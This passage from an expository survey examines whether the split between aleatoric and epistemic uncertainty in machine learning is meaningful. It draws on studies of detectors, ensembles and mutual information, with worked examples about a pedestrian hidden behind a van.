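Some practical evidence favours the method. A controller that used the two estimates to choose between small and large detectors for each video frame needed 58.2% less computation than always running the largest. A controller that used one combined estimate needed 44.6% less. The first controller reduced the overlap between predicted and true boxes by only 0.4%, but the study gives no such figure for the second, so we can't tell whether the two were compared at equal quality.

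In their later robot-arm study, Kumar and colleagues did change one cause at a time. Sensor noise set off the aleatoric alarm on 85.2% of steps and the epistemic alarm on 1.8%. A change in the physics set off the epistemic alarm on 12.4% of steps and the aleatoric alarm on 6.1%, which is close to the aleatoric alarm's usual false-alarm rate. This is good evidence of separation, but only for the study's custom-built signals. The epistemic signal relied on predicting a movement and checking it a moment later, which a detector can't do with a single photograph.

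### What a hidden object calls for

The feature-based study is inconsistent about occlusion. It lists occlusion among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty and states that extra computation can't recover missing information. But it also names "dynamic occlusions" among the causes of the epistemic peaks that make the controller switch to a larger detector. Kumar and colleagues repeat both statements in the robot-arm study.

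Other researchers also disagree about whether uncertainty from missing visual information is aleatoric or epistemic. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* reports high aleatoric estimates in occluded areas and treats this as expected, much as the studies of car detectors do. In *Certainly Uncertain*, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) removed objects from pictures so that questions about those objects had no answer, and classed the resulting uncertainty as epistemic. The definitions allow both readings, because more training images can't remove this uncertainty but a better view can. *JUCAL* notes that measuring an additional quantity can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty can be removed only by a different kind of observation.

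The three-term formula can settle the practical question without a label for the uncertainty. If a van hides all but a pedestrian's legs, part of the uncertainty may come from a network that has seen few half-hidden people. More training images of them would help, and a larger detector might too, so the switching controller could sometimes be right. If the van hides the whole person, no detector can help, and the car has to wait for a better view or slow down. If the mask covers only the door of an obvious car, uncovering it wouldn't change the classification, so the specification term is close to zero and a new picture would help little.

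That term may be difficult to estimate well enough for use in a car. The procedure takes 100 classifications and five generated images per masked picture, although Vashurin and colleagues found that the specification estimate also works with a single answering model. They warn that the estimate will be too low if the generator's fill-ins vary too little, and too high if they are implausible. If the generator never produces an image with a motorized tricycle behind a van, none of the three estimates will reflect that possibility, because the networks classify only the generated images.

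Rare dangers are a problem even for a perfect generator. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a pedestrian is behind the van. Five random fill-ins will all miss the pedestrian 90% of the time ($0.98^5$), and if the networks are certain about each version, the specification estimate is then zero. Even with unlimited fill-ins it would be only 0.098 nats, because the logarithmic loss treats every wrong label alike. Paplhám and colleagues ask researchers to state which decision an epistemic estimate is meant to support, and that makes sense here too. A 2% chance of a pedestrian hardly matters when labelling the object behind the van, but it may matter more than anything else in the picture when deciding how fast to drive past.

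## Whether two categories are the right ones

The three-term method for masked images was a response to a gap in the usual division, which has no separate category for uncertainty that a better view would reduce. Critics also object to the two concepts themselves and to the formulas and networks that estimate them. Better networks could resolve some objections about estimation, but not the objection that a concept is unclear.

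### A pedestrian behind a van

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, which is about engineering risk and reliability, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. The label therefore depends on what the modeller can do. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that the label has no absolute meaning, and say it depends on the inputs, the possible outputs, the candidate models and the process that produces the data.

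Suppose a camera frame shows a parked van, and a pedestrian stands behind the van in one out of five scenes that look exactly like this one. Even a perfect model of single frames can only give the pedestrian a probability of 0.2, which has an entropy of 0.500 nats. More labelled frames would not reduce the entropy, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for a network that receives one frame.

If a second camera can see behind the van, a network that has learned to use both images has no uncertainty left about the pedestrian, although nothing in the street has changed. A later frame from the first camera can remove part of the uncertainty. If the car rolls forward until half of the hidden pavement comes into view, and a pedestrian who stands still is equally likely to be in either half, the pedestrian appears one time in ten. If no one appears, the probability that someone is in the part still hidden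 is 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, with an entropy of 0.349 nats. The average entropy after the move is 0.9 × 0.349 = 0.314 nats. The move therefore removes an average of 0.186 nats of uncertainty that was irreducible for the single frame.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding inputs, such as the extra view, lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. For the ideal learner in the discussion of the ImageNet benchmark, the epistemic estimate was about $1/(2n)$ after $n$ labels for one kind of image. With 1,000 labels for the single-frame scene, that is 0.0005 nats. If a second view divides the scene into ten kinds that are each still ambiguous, each kind has about 100 labels and the estimate rises to 0.005 nats.

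Time also affects the label. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, apply an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to chatbots, which can ask a user for more information. While the chatbot can still ask, its uncertainty is epistemic. When it stops asking, the same uncertainty becomes aleatoric, and it becomes epistemic again if the chatbot finds another question to ask. Similarly, a car approaching the van with two seconds to spare can wait for a better view, but when it has to brake or drive on, it must treat the 0.2 as final. On this account, calling an uncertainty aleatoric mostly tells other people that the modeller doesn't intend to reduce it.

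Gruber and colleagues say that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge, and compare the dispute to the one between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians. A frequentist can take the 0.2 as the rate at which pedestrians stand behind vans in scenes like this. A Bayesian can object that a pedestrian either is or isn't behind this particular van, so the 0.2 expresses what the observer doesn't know.

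The label is still not arbitrary, because once an engineer has fixed what the network receives and what may change, there is one correct label for the uncertainty about the van. But the label means less than people commonly assume. At best, a high aleatoric estimate from a single-frame network means that more labelled single frames won't help, but a second camera or a short wait still might.

### Definitions that class the same case differently

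Kirchhof and colleagues list nine schools of thought about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, some of which contradict each other even when everyone agrees on the inputs and the model. In one of their examples, a learner has narrowed the possibilities for an image to two that seem equally likely. Either the answer is always "car" or it is never "car".

In this example, if epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between plausible models, it is as high as possible, with mutual information at its two-class maximum of 0.693 nats. If it is the number of models that remain plausible, it is close to zero, because the learner has eliminated all but two of infinitely many. Other researchers define it by how little training data lies near the image, and the example doesn't include enough information to apply that definition.

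The number of candidates reflects how much the learner has already learned, though it seems an odder choice than disagreement here, since a learner with two opposite candidates still has no idea what to predict. That learner needs only one more label to settle on a candidate, whereas a learner that considers every probability plausible would need many. Disagreement and the number of candidates are both reasonable things to measure, but giving them the same name causes confusion.

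Common definitions also conflict when a model is too simple. Suppose a small network can't tell cars from vans, the training set contains equal numbers of each, and a larger network could tell them apart perfectly. However much data it is trained on, the small network can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, which is an entropy of 0.693 nats. One common definition counts all of this entropy as aleatoric, and another counts all of it as epistemic.

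| Definition of aleatoric uncertainty | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| What remains for the best model of the chosen kind | 0.693 | 0 |
| What remains for an ideal predictor that sees the same image | 0 | 0.693 |

Supporters of the top row's definition argue that the uncertainty is irreducible because unlimited data would not reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's scheme follows the bottom row, because choosing a richer kind of model can also reduce uncertainty. Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part, so a disagreement about one term is also a disagreement about the other.

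Alamri, Caprio and Brown show the same effect in an experiment in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. They built a two-class problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. Networks with only one or two units per hidden layer remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, even after training on 20,000 examples. Someone who could only add data would have taken this excess for noise, but it vanished with wider networks. With only 200 examples, however, wide networks became overconfident.

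They conclude that "Is this uncertainty reducible?" is an incomplete question unless one names the resource, such as more data, a larger model or more computing time for training. Kirchhof and colleagues give similar advice. They find the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" useful as rough labels, but ask researchers to follow them with an exact definition and a statement of what the estimate is for. The engineer with the small network would then know whether a bigger one could reduce a high aleatoric value.

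### Two words for many quantities

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two terms are too few for the concepts researchers need. They find "aleatoric" used for at least four quantities: the entropy a model's prediction would still have after unlimited data, the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data, and the average entropy of the model's current outputs. They find "epistemic" used for the reduction in entropy that unlimited data would bring, the uncertainty about the weights, and mutual information.

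These quantities can coincide, but they generally differ. For example, uncertainty about the weights need not lead to uncertainty about the output. If two units exchange all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, so it doesn't matter which unit has which weights.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision instead. One lists the possible actions and assigns each a loss in each situation. The uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any action achieves, given one's beliefs about the situation. If the action is to estimate a distance and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state a probability for each label and the loss is the logarithmic loss, the uncertainty is the entropy.

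For a car, other losses may matter more. Suppose that braking always has a loss of 1, and that driving on has a loss of 1,000 if a pedestrian is in the way and 0 otherwise. With a 2% chance of a pedestrian, driving on has an expected loss of 20, so the car should brake, and the uncertainty (the expected loss of the better action) is 1. With a 50% chance, the uncertainty is still 1, although the entropy is seven times as high. With a 0.01% chance, the car should drive on, and the uncertainty is 0.1.

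The same arithmetic gives the value of looking again. If the chance is 2% and a free second view would settle the matter, the car would have to brake only 2% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.02. The view is therefore worth 0.98.

Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in loss when new data arrives. Calculating it requires specifying how the model learns and where the data will come from. With unlimited data, the definition divides the loss into a reducible and an irreducible part. Because nobody has unlimited data, they recommend estimating the reduction from a realistic amount instead of dwelling on that limit.

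They also explain why mutual information can misjudge what more data would do. The formula uses only the model's current beliefs, so in effect the model simulates its own future data, and the simulation is wrong if those beliefs are wrong. For example, the learner that considers every probability of "car" equally plausible has a total entropy of 0.693 nats and a mutual information of 0.193 nats, whatever the true probability is. But the reduction in entropy it will actually get from unlimited labels depends on that probability.

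| True probability of "car" | Entropy now | Entropy after unlimited labels | Actual reduction | Mutual information now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.193 |

If all probabilities really are equally common, 0.193 is correct on average, but it can be far off for a particular kind of image. The reduction in entropy can even be negative. After a single "car" label, the learner gives "car" a probability of two thirds, with an entropy of 0.637 nats and a mutual information of 0.137. If the true probability is 0.5, further labels will raise the entropy to 0.693. Mutual information is never below zero, so it can't predict this increase.

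Bickford Smith and colleagues ran similar tests with models simple enough for exact Bayesian calculation, so the errors could not have come from a poor approximation such as dropout. The estimates were inaccurate with little data and improved as observations increased to 1,000. They note that in some earlier experiments with few training examples, assuming that all of the entropy was reducible would have worked better than relying on mutual information.

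Mutual information still works well in active learning. In their experiments, selecting training examples by mutual information worked better than selecting them by total entropy, even where total entropy was the better guide to the long-run reduction. They attribute this to active learning adding only a few labels at a time. In their simple models, mutual information was a more accurate estimate of how much the next label would reveal about the weights than of how unlimited labels would change the prediction. They don't claim that this holds everywhere, but it fits Depeweg and colleagues' successes on small problems.

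The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are clearly overloaded. It is less clear that the division itself has failed, because the decision-based alternative also divides uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part. The alternative replaces a vague reference to "more data" with a definite plan for collecting it, which a defender of the two categories could accept as an improvement. Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that no uncertainty calculated from a model alone can show whether to trust the model. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 for the probability of a pedestrian have the same entropy, so if the true probability is 0.7, only a comparison with real outcomes will show that 0.3 is wrong.

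### Uncertainty that training data never removes

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young gives a small example in which the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the standard definition. Each input is of type 0 or type 1. Every training input is of type 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the label of every type-1 input. The task is to predict the label of a type-1 input.

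The coin flips contain no information about the hidden bit, so the best prediction is 50:50, with a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats. Someone who knew the bit would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero. Mutual information between the bit and the label is therefore 0.693 nats, and the measure classes all the uncertainty as epistemic. But a million more training examples would leave it at 0.693, because they would all be coin flips. If epistemic uncertainty is what Kendall and Gal said can be "explained away given enough data", this uncertainty isn't epistemic. It isn't aleatoric either, because the aleatoric part is zero and a single labelled input of type 1 would remove the uncertainty.

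Something similar could happen with a dataset of street images. Suppose annotators always give the striped poles beside mountain roads the same label, either "traffic sign" or "street furniture", but a network has been trained only on city streets. The network could learn which label they use from one labelled image of these poles, but not from more city images.

Young proposes three categories instead of two. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden facts. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source, while mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source. An engineer can't tell from a single epistemic number whether to collect more data or different data. Calibration tests won't reveal the problem either, because a network that has reached the 50:50 prediction passes all of them.

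The exact contradiction requires that the training data contain no type-1 inputs. Young also considers the case where they are rare and their labels follow the hidden bit 90% of the time. The epistemic term then starts at 0.368 nats, and ten labelled type-1 inputs reduce it to 0.006 or less. If only one training input in 10,000 is of type 1, ordinary data collection will eventually reduce the term too, so the textbook definition still holds. After 7,800 inputs, however, at least 0.092 nats remain, because there is still a 46% chance that the learner has seen no type-1 input. Few driving datasets are certain to exclude a condition entirely, but many contain some conditions too rarely for ordinary collection to help much.

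In a variant of the example, more data from the usual source slightly increased the epistemic term, from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32. This is compatible with Fellaji and colleagues' proof that mutual information falls on average under exact Bayesian inference, because the proof concerns information about all of the model's weights, while Young's figure concerns one hidden feature of a process with other unknown parts.

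The obvious response is that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some kind of data. Young accepts that most practitioners would say this if asked, but argues that it gives up the simple definition, because reducibility then depends on which data one may collect. In practice, people often follow the simple definition anyway. Active learning programs respond to a high epistemic estimate by requesting more data from the same source, and researchers check an estimator by testing whether its estimates fall as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did.

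The result therefore challenges a common shorthand more than the underlying idea. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's general description uses the phrase "additional information", which would include a mountain road. The new categories subdivide the epistemic one and leave the aleatoric one unchanged.

### Wrong models and changed conditions

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish three predictors: the ideal one, the best one that a given kind of model can represent, and the one that training produces. They define model uncertainty as uncertainty about the gap between the first two, and approximation uncertainty as uncertainty about the gap between the last two. They count both as epistemic, but more data of the same kind is certain to help only with approximation uncertainty.

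Measuring model uncertainty would require judging how plausible each possible kind of model is, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman don't consider practical. They think model uncertainty can usually be neglected for neural networks, which can represent almost any function. But training doesn't always find the right function, even when the network can represent it. In Jiménez and colleagues' experiment, the ensemble mistook rapid oscillations for noise. This error was epistemic by Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definitions, but it ended up in the aleatoric estimate.

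Uncertainty is even harder to assess when conditions can change. One can estimate a coin's bias, and how uncertain that estimate is, from repeated tosses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that assessing the uncertainty would become difficult, if not impossible, if someone might swap the coin between tosses or if a new rule allowed a third result, "invalid".

Perception networks face both problems. A new camera is like a swapped coin, and the horse in Williams and colleagues' road image is like the new result because it has no label of its own. The networks in an ensemble may disagree about the horse, which can be a sign of trouble, but none of them can label it as a horse because they all share the same list of labels.

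Several authors want a separate category for such cases. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, define ontological errors as errors in how a model represents a system and its uncertainties, and say that testing the model against observations exposes them. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in similar terms. The engineers' analysis gave too little weight to how the rubber seals would behave at temperatures outside its calibrated range, so greater precision within that range would not have helped. The paper makes the same point about a deep network that receives inputs from an unfamiliar distribution. Aldomà and colleagues add "domain uncertainty" to the usual pair and argue that any meaningful analysis needs all three.

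These cases could also stay in the epistemic category, since not knowing whether a model fits the world is a form of ignorance. The practical argument for a separate name is that it might stop people from treating a low epistemic estimate as evidence that the model's assumptions are right. Ensembles and dropout can't test those assumptions because the models they compare all share them. But a new name doesn't provide a way to measure the uncertainty, which, as Marzocchi and Jordan say, requires observations from outside the model.

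### The case for keeping the division

The defence of the two categories begins with the fact that a single probability can't express how sure a forecaster is of it. In an example Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow from Kull and Flach, a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% while being very unsure of that figure for lack of data. A few more records could easily change the 20% but would hardly change the 50%. A system that stores only the chance of rain can't distinguish these cases, so it has no basis for deciding whether more records are worth collecting.

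Purely aleatoric and purely epistemic uncertainty both exist, at least in theory. The toss of a coin known to be fair is uncertain only because of chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the opposite case, a learner whose labels are never wrong and whose inputs fully determine the answer. It starts with a set of candidate rules and discards each one that makes a mistake on the training data. If the remaining rules disagree about a new point, the learner's uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

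In their illustration, each rule draws a rectangle and labels everything inside it positive. If the rectangle's sides must be horizontal and vertical, the training points may determine whether a new point is positive. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, some that fit the training points include the new point and others exclude it. The learner's ignorance depends on its starting assumptions, but once those are fixed, the kind of uncertainty is clear.

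Sale, Kotelevskii, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) defend the division in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Alamri and colleagues, the defence is that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a stated setup, which determines what may change, such as the amount of data, the inputs or the kind of model. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. On this view, the reported failures are "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks", or come from assumptions that the critics left unstated.

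This is a good answer to the example of the van. If the categories are relative to a setup, the label should change when the car gets a second camera. This answer also deals with the conflict over the small network, since the table's two rows describe different setups, one with a fixed network and another where the engineer may choose a larger network. Young's example fits too, once the setup states where new data may come from.

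The critics also keep more of the division than their titles suggest. Bickford Smith and colleagues still divide uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part, and Young subdivides one category but leaves the other unchanged. Alamri and colleagues find the terms overloaded in the literature but agree that they are meaningful once the learning scenario is precise.

Structural engineers have argued about the terms for longer and still use them. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider the division useful in practice, even though it depends on the modeller. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* calls it essential to be clear about one's assumptions, and uses the wind load on a building as an example. Both terms are needed to describe this case, because the wind is random and engineers' description of that randomness is also uncertain, since they estimate its statistics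 from past measurements and can improve the estimates with more data.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is easier to defend as meaningful than as indispensable. Kirchhof and colleagues describe systems that first check whether an input lies too far from the training data and then check an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. Either check can stop the system from answering. The designer has to decide what each check is for and assess how well it works, but doesn't have to call one epistemic and the other aleatoric.

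If every statement about reducibility is relative to a setup, as this defence holds, then "the epistemic uncertainty is 0.3" is incomplete, like "the car is moving at 30" without a unit. An engineer who receives aleatoric and epistemic numbers from a supplier needs to know which parts of the setup the supplier assumed could change. People commonly read the first number as sensor noise and the second as a warning about unfamiliar data, which leaves out that assumption.

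### Blaming the idea or the estimate

If we knew the exact value of both uncertainties for any image, under a stated definition, the ceiling in the entropy split would no longer matter, and neither would the errors in mutual information when there is little data. Any correlation left on ImageNet would be a fact about the images. But the van would still be a problem unless we had specified which views the car could get, and the horse would still be missing from the label list.

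Kirchhof and colleagues cite the high ImageNet correlations to support their claim that nobody can split the uncertainties exactly, but this mixes the two kinds of complaint. Those correlations show that the tested methods don't separate the uncertainties. In Wizgall and colleagues' tasks, both true values were known and their average rank correlation was only 0.42, so the concepts can be quite distinct in a setting that defines them fully. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise see the entanglement as a sign that the estimators are inaccurate when data is limited.

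Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate this objection and also offer theoretical arguments. They quote Gruber and colleagues, who found that the uncertainty from noise and the uncertainty from estimation can't simply be added, even in a simple linear model. Whether they add depends on whether they are measured as variances or standard deviations. Suppose the next measurement is predicted from the average of four earlier ones, each with a noise variance of 1. The prediction error has a variance of 1 from the new noise plus 0.25 from the error in the average, or 1.25, so the variances add. The standard deviations don't, since 1 and 0.5 make 1.5, while the square root of 1.25 is about 1.12. The width of a prediction interval is proportional to the standard deviation, so the widths don't add either.

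Their other, more troublesome argument comes from Hüllermeier and colleagues. A learner that knows little about a kind of image also knows little about how noisy the labels for such images are, so its aleatoric estimate is itself epistemically uncertain. The two concepts remain distinct, because the learner's ignorance doesn't change the true noise. But it means that no method can be relied on to give the right aleatoric value on unfamiliar images, where people most want to know whether the sensor or the training data is at fault.

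Young's analysis of ensembles is also a criticism of estimators. In the two-type example with 10% noise, the true epistemic value is 0.368 nats throughout. Young trained eight small networks on many simulated versions of the problem, and their mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Each network had learned that 50:50 is the best single prediction, so they all gave nearly the same prediction, and the entropy split counted nearly all the uncertainty as aleatoric.

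Young's result is different for an ordinary deep ensemble, which trains on one dataset. For linear models with more weights than examples, the disagreement is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the epistemic estimate without changing what anyone knows. Young expects real ensembles to fall somewhere between these two extremes. Proper training methods might avoid both without changing the definition of epistemic uncertainty, for instance by drawing the starting weights from a distribution that expresses actual prior beliefs.

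The usual tests of epistemic estimates can be misleading. Even a perfect estimate can do poorly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Paplhám and colleagues show that active learning has a similar problem as a test, because its best strategy also differs from the scores researchers commonly use as epistemic estimates.
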